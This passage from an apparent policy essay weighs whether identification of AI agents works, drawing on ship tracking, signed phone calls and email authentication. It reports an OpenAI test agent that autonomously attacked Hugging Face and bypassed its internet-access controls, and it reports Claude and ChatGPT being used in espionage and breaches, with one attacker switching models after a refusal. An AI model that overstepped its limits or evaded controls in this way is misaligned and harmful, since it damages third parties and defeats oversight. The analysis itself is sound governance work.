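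A harder objection to answer is that a company that decides which agents may enter can favour its own. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity accused Amazon of wanting to stifle competitors, promote its own AI tools and show customers more advertising. Perplexity has an obvious interest in that account, but some of Amazon's own complaints support it. Constantin reports that Amazon objects to agents bypassing the personalisation built into its shopping pages, an objection that has little to do with security. The Ninth Circuit also thought the injunction would reduce consumer choice.

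Amazon replies that a business may choose its partners. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents with food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The security concern also has a basis, since Engadget reports that Muse once leaked a user's address online. But a restaurant that refuses a delivery app has many competitors, while a customer can't easily move years of purchases and a subscription from Amazon to another store.

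This conflict is hard to avoid because, under the coverage formula, refusal works best where one company controls access, and that company also has the most power to abuse it. Regulators could require such companies to publish their conditions, apply them to their own agents and admit any agent that meets them. Amazon could still refuse an agent that hides its identity or mishandles passwords, but could no longer refuse one for not viewing advertisements.

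## What happened when ships, callers and email senders had to identify themselves

AI agent identification is too new to have much of a record. But ships, telephone callers and email senders have been identifying themselves for years, and there is some evidence for each of who complied and what identification achieved.

### Ships that broadcast and ships that don't

Many ships carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity and position under the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The broadcasts help ships avoid one another. Satellites and shore stations also pick them up, so outsiders can follow a ship and often learn who owns it. As with a user-agent string, the sender controls what is broadcast, so a crew can turn the transponder off or send a false position.

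A crew can't hide a ship's hull from radar as easily as it can turn off AIS. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) used satellite radar, which works at night and through cloud, to look for ships that AIS missed. The images, taken from 2017 to 2021, covered more than 15% of the ocean, mostly coastal waters, where over three-quarters of industrial activity takes place. Software found the vessels in the images, estimated their lengths and separated fishing vessels from the rest. The researchers then compared these detections with 53 billion AIS positions and counted a vessel as not publicly tracked if no broadcast matched it.

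Public tracking missed 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels and 21–30% of other vessels, such as tankers and cargo ships. On average, about 63,300 vessels were in the area at any moment, and a little under half were fishing. So roughly 30,000 vessels, nearly half the total, were missing from public tracking.

Most of these ships may not have broken any rule. Whether a vessel has to use AIS depends on its country, its size and what it does. Satellites also receive AIS signals poorly in some busy coastal waters, and some governments restrict the data from shore stations. Paolo and colleagues point out that many of the cargo and energy vessels they couldn't match were in Asian waters with poor reception, so some of them may have been broadcasting.

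The worst offenders seem to operate mostly outside the system. According to earlier work that Paolo and colleagues cite, the largest recent cases of illegal fishing and forced labour involved fleets that mostly didn't use AIS. Their own map showed that the densest fishing in the world from 2017 to 2019 was off the western side of the Korean Peninsula, where nobody had mapped it before. Fishing there peaked every May, when China stops fishing in its own waters, and fell by 85% when North Korea closed its borders during the pandemic. The timing suggests where many of the boats came from, but radar images don't show a ship's name or owner.

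AIS is still useful to investigators because most large merchant ships broadcast on it. A coastguard with radar images can set aside the ships it can already identify and send a patrol to check the rest. In the Galápagos Marine Reserve, for example, researchers found an average of just over five untracked fishing vessels a week, which is few enough to check.

### Estimating what both sources miss

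Two independent sources can also give an estimate of how many ships neither of them sees. In its simplest form, the calculation is

N = A × R / B,

where N is the total number of ships, A is the number that AIS shows, R is the number that radar shows, and B is the number that appear in both. Suppose AIS shows 100 ships, radar shows 80, and 40 appear in both. Radar has found 40% of the ships known from AIS. If it also finds 40% of the silent ones, the total is 100 × 80 / 40 = 200. The two sources together show only 140 different ships, so another 60 are out there unseen.

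The estimate of 200 depends on a weak assumption, that radar detects silent ships as easily as broadcasting ones. Paolo and colleagues' method detected over 90% of vessels at least 50 metres long but a smaller share of 25-metre ones. If silent ships tend to be smaller, the true total is higher.

*Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* combined AIS and radar to estimate the size of longline fleets, which fish with long lines of baited hooks. The study covered almost 1.2 million square kilometres of the Pacific and Indian Oceans. The researchers found almost no activity in the waters they imaged off French Polynesia and Kiribati, which suggests that no large hidden fleet was operating there. AIS alone could not have shown this because it doesn't detect ships that aren't broadcasting.

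A website could try the same calculation with agents. It would run a behavioural detector on all its visitors, measure what share of the self-declared agents the detector recognised, and use that share to estimate how many undeclared agents it had missed. Agents built to look human would make the estimate too low, and people mistaken for agents would make it too high. On a site with few agents, the second error could easily be larger.

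### Signed telephone calls

Scammers often spoof their calls, making a false number appear on the recipient's phone. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, requires phone companies to counter spoofing with a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The company that puts a call onto the network signs the caller's number, and the company that delivers the call checks the signature. Only authorised companies can get the certificates needed for signing, so the system is stricter than Web Bot Auth, in which anyone with a domain can publish a key.

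The signature includes a grade. An A means the company knows its customer and has verified her right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but hasn't verified that right. A C means it has no relationship with the caller, for instance because the call came from abroad.

After about five years, roughly half of calls arrive signed. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) puts the share at 54.8%, its highest so far, based on calls that hundreds of phone companies received. These companies buy call-authentication software from TransNexus, so they may not be typical. The share had earlier fallen from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025, according to TransNexus data cited in the FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in May. It had recovered only to 42.3% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from April 2026* (2026).

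Signed calls are much more common between the largest phone companies. TNS (2025), which sells call-analysis services, found that 84% of call traffic between seven leading US providers was signed and verified in the first half of 2025.

A signature says less about whether a call is welcome. From TransNexus' figures for August 2026, one can work out how many robocalls (automated calls) arrive with each grade:

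| Grade | Calls per 1,000 received | Share that are robocalls | Robocalls per 1,000 received |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 338 | 1.6% | 5.4 |
| B | 57 | 3.8% | 2.2 |
| C | 80 | 7.8% | 6.2 |

A call graded A is about one-fifth as likely to be a robocall as a call graded C, so the grade is informative. But because A is by far the most common grade, about 39% of graded robocalls have an A. Some of these robocalls are lawful, such as reminders of doctor's appointments.

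The figures for illegal calls are worse. According to an industry filing that the FCC quotes, 48% of illegal calls had an A. In another filing, the American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that falsely displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. An A on such a call is false, but a B isn't a claim about the number. Both filings come from organisations that want the FCC to act, and the FCC hasn't published its own count.

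### Phone companies that vouch for anyone

The grades are unreliable largely because each company grades its own customers and earns money from their calls. TNS told the FCC that in the first half of 2025, certain top-tier companies gave an A to around 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while companies outside the top tier gave an A to 57% of theirs. In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom relied on its customer's own assurance about the numbers and gave an A to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that used an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice.

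In one analysis that the FCC cites, 25 companies accounted for 80% of the illegal calls and 45 for 90%. With so few companies involved, enforcement should be manageable, since the authority that governs the system can withdraw a company's right to sign calls. But the authority told the FCC that it had never permanently withdrawn that right on its own initiative, except from companies that failed to pay their fees or supply revenue data.

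Government orders have had more effect. STI-GA's *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026), from the governing authority itself, describes the removal and addition of many authorised companies that year after enforcement and other orders from the FCC. On 19 November 2026 the FCC also voted to bar several Chinese telecoms firms from direct access to US phone numbers, as Phillips (2026) reports in *Fed up with robocalls?*

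### The gap in the older networks

STIR/SHAKEN signatures travel only over networks that use internet technology. If a call passes through older equipment, the signature is lost, and the company that delivers the call can't tell whether anyone signed it. The company therefore can't refuse all unsigned calls without cutting off many honest callers.

TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* summarizes what companies and trade groups told the FCC. Eight of them named the loss of signatures on older networks as a weakness, and five named false A grades. Some industry groups also say that scammers' calls are sent through these networks on purpose. That is plausible, but routing calls to save money would lose signatures too, and the published figures don't separate the two causes.

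Unsigned calls currently face no consequence for lacking a signature. The FCC has proposed to forbid phone companies from choosing an older route to remove a signature. Its proposal would also require companies to block unsigned calls that reach them directly over internet networks, except emergency calls and calls entering from abroad.

Investigators can use a STIR/SHAKEN signature to find the company that put a call on the network. According to one firm's figures, the originating company had signed the call in about 65% of traced cases. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Weighs Efforts to Address Robocalls as Industry Pushes Back* (2026) reports that the FCC's measures as a whole have reduced some kinds of spoofing, but that scam calls from overseas or through resold numbers continue.

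TNS's *Mind the STIR/SHAKEN gap* (2023) credits the system with reducing the seven largest companies' share of unwanted robocalls from 8% in the first half of 2022 to 2% a year later. This doesn't show that people received fewer robocalls, because the share could have fallen if other companies were carrying more of them.

### Email and the large mailbox providers

Email began with no check on the sender's address, so anyone could send a message that appeared to come from a bank. Three standards now address this. SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server signs each message, and the recipient's provider checks the signature against a key published under the domain. DMARC checks whether the domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the one in the sender address that the reader sees. It also lets the domain's owner ask providers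 to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

For years this was largely voluntary. Many domain owners never set it up, and many others used their DMARC record to ask providers to take no action. In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that bulk senders would have to use all three standards from February 2024. Google applied the rule to anyone who sends around 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders also had to offer an easy way to unsubscribe and keep spam complaints low. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for its consumer mailboxes in 2025.

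Google later said that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 265 billion. Nobody outside Google can check these figures, but a large effect is plausible. A shop that sends newsletters needs to reach its customers with Gmail addresses, and setting up the standards costs it little.

A fraudster can still buy a domain that resembles a bank's for a few dollars, set up all three authentication standards correctly and pass every check. Someone who has broken into a real mailbox can pass them too. Authentication makes it harder to forge a domain's exact address, but only if the domain's owner asks receiving servers to reject forgeries, which Google's rule didn't require. Security companies estimate that spam still makes up close to half of all email.

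Once email senders had to identify themselves, mailbox providers had a reliable name to attach a reputation to. If thousands of people report messages from one domain as spam, the provider can refuse further messages from it without the risk of blocking a business whose address a spammer forged. A new domain has no reputation, so providers can limit how much it sends at first.

Email authentication has also caused problems for honest senders. Forwarding a message can make it fail SPF, and a mailing list that adds a line to each message can break the DKIM signature. A small club that runs its own mail server may also have more trouble getting its email delivered than a marketing company does.

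### Conditions that helped

The three systems differ in who can contradict a false or missing identity, and in what happens to someone who doesn't provide one:

| System | Independent evidence | Treatment of the unidentified | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIS | Satellite radar | Usually none unless a patrol investigates | Many national governments |
| STIR/SHAKEN | Call tracing and complaints | Phone companies still connect most unsigned calls | FCC, governing authority and thousands of phone companies |
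| Email authentication | Spam reports and content filters | Large providers can reject or quarantine bulk mail | A few large mailbox providers |

A few gatekeepers seem to have changed behaviour fastest by refusing those who did not identify themselves. The law required phone companies to sign calls, but after about five years only around half of calls arrived signed. Google and Yahoo had no legal power over bulk senders, but they could stop the senders' email from reaching customers. The comparison is rough because older telephone equipment would have been a problem under any rule, while email senders mostly had to change some settings.

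The number of companies that have to cooperate also matters. In April 2026, the FCC's database of plans against robocalls listed 10,872 voice providers, and a company turned away by one provider can try the others.

Independent evidence helped most with ships, where radar made it possible to measure noncompliance that AIS data alone had badly misrepresented. Paolo and colleagues found that Asia had 70% of all the fishing vessels they detected, although AIS broadcasts had suggested that Europe and Asia had comparable amounts of industrial fishing. But radar didn't make any ship turn on its transponder, so a government still had to send someone to enforce the rules.

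The telephone case shows more clearly than the ship and email cases that whoever vouches for an identity must lose something when the claim is false. An AI company that vouches for its customers' agents has the same conflict of interest as a phone company that grades its customers' calls. Its signatures will be more useful if service providers can hold it accountable for what those agents do.

Three cases are too few to show how much each condition contributed, especially since they measure different things. But they suggest that publishing a standard and waiting for people to adopt it has little effect on anyone with a reason to stay out.

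### Why agents are harder

Ships are expensive and slow, and they have to come into port. If a coastguard seizes one, the owner can't quickly replace it. But anyone can copy an AI agent at almost no cost, and its operator doesn't need a licence. Penalties on one agent's identity therefore hurt its operator much less than losing a ship hurts its owner, or losing the right to sign calls hurts a phone company.

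Email is the closest of the three to the case of AI agents, because a spammer's domain is about as easy to replace as an agent's identity. Mailbox providers cope because a spammer has to send thousands of messages, which the providers can use to judge the sender. A shop has no comparable evidence when an agent makes a single fraudulent purchase.

Agents also have no real equivalent of satellite radar. Fingerprinting is the closest, but a program's behaviour is far easier to change than a ship's size. A large metal object that radar detects in the middle of the ocean is also probably a ship, whereas a website's visitor could be a person or a program.

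## Whether visibility misses the actors who do the most harm

People who use agents for ordinary tasks such as booking flights have no reason to hide them, but card thieves do. If most operators resemble one of these two groups, agent identification will give regulators a nearly complete record of harmless agents and very little information about harmful ones.

### The selection argument

The argument has four steps:

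1. Identification costs a harmless operator little, so she accepts it.
2. An operator who plans serious harm loses most if someone identifies him, so he will go to the most trouble to prevent it.
3. He can prevent it at a price he is willing to pay.
4. The agents that remain identified are therefore mostly the least dangerous ones.

If planned harm also outweighs accidental harm, visibility misses most of the harm.

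The incentive behind this is easy to write down. An operator gains by hiding if

q × L > c,

where q is the chance that identification leads to a penalty, L is the size of the penalty, and c is the cost of hiding. A thief who faces a 10% chance of losing €50,000 will pay up to €5,000 to hide. The woman in Oslo faces no penalty, so even a free disguise does nothing for her.

The premises are all empirical, and some are weaker than they seem. Identification is a small burden for the woman, but a larger one for a company whose agents websites would turn away, or for someone who self-hosts to keep medical questions private. So many operators who hide do no harm. The most harmful operators also don't always have the most to lose from being identified. A state's hackers may be where no foreign court can reach them, which makes q close to zero, and they may not care much whether an AI company learns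 who they are.

Whether a harmful operator can hide and still use a capable enough model changes over time, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months and keep improving. The most important premise also has the least evidence, because nobody has measured how much of the harm from AI agents is accidental and how much is intentional.

### Agents covered and harm covered

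The share of harm that identification covers is

C = h₁p₁ + h₂p₂ + h₃p₃ + h₄p₄,

where h is the share of all harm that a group causes and p is the chance that the measures identify the operator behind it. The table uses invented numbers for the four kinds of noncompliant actor. It counts honest operators with the careless ones, since neither intends any harm.

| Group | Share of agents | Share of harm (h) | Chance of identification (p) | Harm covered (h × p) |
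|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and careless operators | 90% | 30% | 95% | 28.5% |
| Companies that hide their agents | 8% | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Criminals who use hosted models | 1.9% | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Well-resourced groups that self-host | 0.1% | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| All | 100% | 100% | | 47% |

Applying the same chances to the shares of agents gives 90% coverage, so a government could truthfully announce that it can identify nine in ten agents even though more than half of the harm comes from operators it can't identify.

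The two coverage figures differ because the well-resourced groups do as much harm as the honest and careless operators while running one nine-hundredth as many agents. If every agent did equal harm, the figures would be the same. If the well-resourced groups caused 50% of the harm and the honest and careless operators 10%, coverage of harm would fall to 29%.

By the same formula, identifying every honest and careless operator would add 1.5 percentage points. Raising the chance of identifying criminals on hosted models from 40% to 60% would add 6 points, although these criminals run only 1.9% of the agents.

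These chances can change once the measures exist. If stricter checks at deployers push some criminals to self-hosted agents, and half of the criminals' harm moves to the bottom row, coverage drops from 47% to 42%.

C measures harm whose author somebody can identify, which is more than the harm that identification prevents.

### An espionage campaign on a hosted model

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group and counts roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets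 and approved the main steps.

This group was detected, although according to the selection argument it should not have been. It had enough skill to build its own software for directing many agents at once, and a state sponsor could presumably have paid for a few servers, but it used accounts with an American company. The company spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts as it found them and notified organisations that the group had attacked.

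But visibility worked slowly, because each task the group gave Claude looked legitimate in isolation and only the sustained activity revealed the campaign. Anthropic published no evidence for the link to the Chinese state, so outsiders have to take that claim on trust. The evidence that the attackers used hosted accounts is much stronger, because the accounts were on Anthropic's own service.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a later case of this kind. An operator whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The operator stole mail from drone manufacturers and had agents rebuild its malicious software whenever a security product detected it.

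### The breaches in Mexico

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies. The stolen data included 195 million identities and tax records, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* reports that Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands.

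Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* (2026) reports that the security firm Gambit, which investigated the breaches, found a single operator behind them. Live Science describes a small group. Either way, this was criminal use of hosted models, and it did damage on a scale that people used to associate with states. Anthropic similarly says of its 2026 cases that AI has closed much of the gap in labour and tools between individuals and state-sponsored operations.

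If Anthropic is right, the selection argument is somewhat weaker, because a larger share of serious harm would come from people who have an account somewhere. In the table, moving 10 points of harm from the well-resourced groups to the criminals would raise coverage from 47% to 50.5%.

Chocron and colleagues cite the espionage campaign and the Mexican breaches as evidence that malicious operators, like everyone else, depend on hosted models because those models are easy to get and offer the best capabilities.

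### An intrusion that nobody ordered

The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them and had deliberately made them less likely to refuse harmful cyber requests. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that his company saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) calls the intrusion the first publicly documented cyberattack that an autonomous AI ran from start to finish.

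One of the most serious known incidents came from a company with a registered address, detailed logs and strong reasons to cooperate. The selection argument concerns operators who choose to hide, so it doesn't cover cases like this.

Identification is nonetheless hard to apply to a laboratory's own tests, because most of the measures assume that a deployer is watching its customers. In a test, the deployer is also the operator, so there is no customer account to check, and the laboratory may have switched off the safeguards that would normally raise an alarm. Chan and colleagues' call for visibility into deployed agents covers those that a company uses only internally, and the Hugging Face intrusion is a good reason to include them. If the test agents' outgoing requests had carried an identifier, and the agents had left it in place, Hugging Face could have used it to find out whom to call.

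### How the known cases came to light

These cases are weaker evidence against the selection argument than they look, because deployers can report misuse only on their own services. Anthropic acknowledges in its account of the espionage campaign that it can see only the use of Claude. Its analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 also covers only its own customers.

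With these invented numbers, a regulator who knew only about the identified harm would conclude that well-resourced groups cause about 3% of the harm (1.5 out of 47), when they cause 30%.

Cases that someone other than a deployer discovered are therefore more informative:

| Case | Where the model ran | Who or what exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked espionage, 2025 | Anthropic's service | Anthropic |
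| Russian-linked espionage, 2026 | Anthropic's service | Anthropic |
| Mexican breaches | Anthropic's and OpenAI's services | Security researchers |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's research systems | Hugging Face, for the intrusion itself |
| Hijacked models, 2026 | Other people's exposed machines | A decoy computer |

Gambit discovered the Mexican breaches because the attacker's conversations with Claude were accessible online, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government*. An equally careless attacker with a self-hosted agent could have left similar records online, so this discovery didn't depend on a deployer. Anthropic said it investigated the claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. That wording suggests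 the company learned of the breaches from the researchers, though it may have noticed some of the activity earlier.

The Mexican case is evidence that a dangerous operator chose hosted models when he had alternatives. It also gives reason to worry about deployers' monitoring, because the campaign against nine government agencies lasted about two months.

The last row of the table supports the opposite conclusion. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an agent that takes over AI models on poorly secured machines and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. The attackers stay anonymous and have no account that a deployer could ban. A honeypot, a decoy that security researchers leave for attackers to find, exposed the operation.

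Attackers have many such machines to hijack. Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), a Reuters article, describes a 293-day study by the security firms SentinelOne and Censys of thousands of open-weight models that people were running on computers reachable from the internet. The researchers could read the standing instructions of roughly a quarter of them and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harm. In hundreds of cases, somebody had explicitly removed the model's safeguards.

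The 7.5% figure describes instructions that could enable harm, and the study didn't establish how many of these models had been used to commit crimes. The study also covers only computers that their owners had left reachable, so it misses careful operators, who matter most to the selection argument.

A fairer sample would start with victims and trace each attack back to the model used. This is difficult because victims often can't identify the model; Hugging Face, for example, couldn't. For now, the cases show that some dangerous actors use hosted models, but not what proportion avoid them.

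### Harm without a hidden operator

One reply to the selection argument is that much of the harm from agents may be accidental. Chocron and colleagues describe an agent that a company tells to reduce customer cancellations. The agent finds that guilt-inducing messages work well and escalates them until they amount to harassment. In another example, a badly configured agent checks prices so often that it overwhelms somebody else's service. The operators would presumably want to know, and an identifier on the messages or requests would let the victims tell them.

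Agents can also cause harm together when each one behaves normally. Chan and colleagues cite the 2010 flash crash, in which automated trading programs contributed to a sudden collapse in US share prices, as an example of the feedback loops that many agents could produce. Investigators of such an event need to know what ordinary agents were doing, so a record that leaves out a few criminals would be almost as useful to them as a complete one.

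This reply is convincing for the harm it covers, but the amount of that harm is unknown and probably differs by field. In customer service or travel booking, accidents may well cause more harm than crimes. In biological weapons, the main fear is of people who intend to cause mass death, and a complete register of everyone else's agents would do little to stop them.

### The price of hiding

Another reply is that visibility measures can reduce harm from operators they never identify. An operator who gives up hosted models has to buy or rent hardware, maintain it and usually accept a less capable model. This raises c in the incentive formula above. Some operators will decide that hiding isn't worth it, and others will hide but achieve less.

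Suppose the well-resourced groups in the table do a quarter less harm because they have to hide. Total harm then falls by 7.5%, even though the chance of identifying these groups is still only 5%. Coverage rises only from 47% to 50%, which greatly understates the benefit.

The espionage campaigns suggest that hiding still had significant drawbacks. Two apparently state-backed operators used an American company's models despite having strong reasons to avoid its monitoring. Perhaps they thought the monitoring was poor or didn't care about losing accounts, but they must also have found the hosted models considerably more convenient or capable than open-weight ones. The Chinese-linked group made that choice in 2025, when open-weight models were further behind on cyberattacks than they are now, and it might choose differently today.

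Stealing access can also cost much less than self-hosting. Anthropic's 2026 account describes how suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, stole AI keys from their victims' software suppliers. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

### Suspicion of unidentified agents

As more honest operators identify their agents, unidentified agents become more suspicious. With the invented numbers, about 9.7% of agents are unidentified, and they cause 53% of the harm. On average, an unidentified agent would do roughly ten times as much harm as an identified one, so a bank would have good reason to look more closely at unidentified agents.

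Most unidentified agents would still be innocent of anything serious. They divide as follows:

| Group | Out of 1,000 agents overall | Out of 1,000 unidentified agents |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and careless operators | 900 | 462 |
| Companies that hide their agents | 80 | 411 |
| Criminals who use hosted models | 19 | 117 |
| Well-resourced groups that self-host | 1 | 10 |

Malicious operators run 20 in every 1,000 agents overall and about 127 in every 1,000 unidentified ones. Checking only unidentified agents therefore makes the search for malicious operators about six times as efficient, but a service provider that treated every unidentified agent as criminal would be wrong about seven times in eight. This level of suspicion justifies a minor precaution, such as a lower spending limit or a request for confirmation, but not reporting the operator to the police.

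The calculation also applies only if the service provider has already recognised the visitor as an agent. A self-hosted agent that passes for a person doesn't raise this suspicion.

The experience with ships provides some support for this reply, though patrols have radar to find the silent ones.

### False confidence

Visibility measures could also make matters worse. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) warns that if monitoring leads people to trust agents and rely on them more, a monitoring failure could have broad and lasting effects. He adds that monitoring identifies problems but doesn't penalise or prevent them.

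A bank, for instance, might stop examining payments from identified agents because so few of those payments are fraudulent. A thief with a stolen credential would then find it easier to move money than before the scheme existed. Similarly, a government official who sees that 90% of agents are identified may decide that the problem is solved and cut the budget for tracing the other 10%, even though those agents cause most of the harm in the example.

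Better reporting would reduce this risk. An agency could publish its coverage separately for each kind of harm and regularly check a sample of incidents reported by victims to see how often an identifier led to the operator. Reporting only the share of agents it covers would make the agency look best. Nobody can measure coverage of harm accurately, because the total is unknown, but even a rough estimate from victims' reports would be more honest than that share alone.

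### Displacement to open models

Stricter identification can also drive harmful operators out of sight. When Claude stopped helping the attacker who targeted Mexican agencies, he turned to ChatGPT, according to Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*. Deployers that share information could track a move like this between their services, but they could not have tracked him to a self-hosted model.

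A criminal wouldn't need to alter a model himself, because models with weakened or removed safety training are widely available. Bollinger and colleagues cite an analysis of 8,608 collections of such model files on Hugging Face, which had 43.1 million tracked downloads. The altered models complied with 80% of unsafe prompts, compared with 19.2% for the originals. The download count doesn't show how many criminals use these models, since one person can download a model many times and many downloaders are researchers or hobbyists.

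*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors because the largest models require hardware and expertise. But a petty fraudster may need only a smaller model.

Whether displacement cancels out the benefit of stricter checks depends on how much less harm the displaced operators do. In the earlier example, criminals responsible for 15% of all harm moved to self-hosted agents. Before the move, 40% of that harm was identifiable, which left 9 points of unidentified harm. Afterwards only 5% is identifiable, which leaves 14.25 points. The checks break even on unidentified harm if the move reduces the harm these criminals do by

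1 − 9 / 14.25 = 37%.

Ordinary fraud would do almost as much harm with a model that is half a year behind, so stricter checks might be counterproductive there. A loss of 37% is more plausible for attacks on well-defended networks, where the best closed models still have a clear lead. This favours strict identity checks for access to the most advanced cyber and biological capabilities, and lighter checks for everything else.

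### Whether hard caps do better

If dangerous operators avoid identification, a government might prefer to limit every agent's autonomy, tools or computing power. An operator who hides an agent usually escapes such limits too, but who could enforce a limit depends on which of the three it covers.

| Cap | Possible enforcer | Effect on accidents | Effect on a self-hosted attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
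| Autonomy | Deployer; operator's own software | Large, if the reviewer pays attention | None |
| Tools | Deployer; provider of the tool | Large | None for software he can download; potentially large for services that others control |
| Computing power | Deployer; cloud company | Limits how far an accident spreads | None on hardware he already owns |

A cap on autonomy would require a person to approve certain steps or review an agent's work at regular intervals. People already did this in the 2025 espionage campaign. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approved the attack. A cap would have changed little, because the person approving the attack wanted it to succeed.

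Requiring human review could still limit the scale of an attack. At ten minutes of review for every four hours of work, one person can supervise 24 agents. If the rule required ten minutes for every hour, that person could supervise only six. But a deployer would struggle to tell whether anyone had read anything in those ten minutes. No such check exists outside the deployers' services, and Markovic reports that the agent running on hijacked models could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

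The cap looks much better against accidents. No person directed OpenAI's agents in their days-long attack on Hugging Face. A competent reviewer who had to approve the agents' work every few hours would have had several chances to stop the attack, provided the agents couldn't bypass the approval system as they bypassed the controls on their internet access.

A deployer can refuse to connect its agents to particular tools, such as one that scans networks for weaknesses. That would not have restricted the espionage group, which supplied its own tools, mostly standard open-source programs for testing security. A deployer could have the model refuse to operate such programs, but this would also affect defenders, who use the same ones.

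Hugging Face encountered that problem during its own investigation. Help Net Security reports that safeguards on leading closed models blocked its requests for help reconstructing the attack because they couldn't distinguish someone responding to an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model. A blanket ban on dangerous tools would put more defenders in that position while attackers kept using downloaded software.

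The selection argument does not apply to caps when the tool belongs to somebody else, such as a DNA supplier that checks every order or a bank that holds every unusually large transfer until the account holder confirms it. Chan and colleagues likewise suggest giving priority to high-risk services, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens. Such caps apply to both self-hosted and hosted agents, but only for harms that depend on these services.

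A deployer can limit how much computing power each account uses, and a cloud company can limit how much each customer rents. These limits would contain a runaway agent and make very large campaigns harder. But an operator with many accounts or stolen keys can exceed the limit in total while each account stays under it, and linking those accounts again requires identification. A cap low enough to stop someone from running three agents on a gaming computer would also prevent the computer from running games.

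Companies that simply forbid their staff to use AI agents face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents software for finding unapproved agents on workplace computers and deliberately leaves out blocking. The paper argues that blocking without visibility only pushes use into less visible channels.

A limit on which models developers may release would reach self-hosted agents, because it would apply before anyone could download the weights. Its drawbacks are in dispute. Nvidia and other members of an alliance for open AI security tools signed a letter in July 2026 urging American policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models, as did OpenAI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that open access could help attackers more than defenders in some cases, and that rigorous testing before release should determine whether a model is too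 dangerous. His company sells closed models, but testing each model is a better basis for restrictions than treating all open models alike. Even then, the limit would work only on future models and in countries that enforced it.
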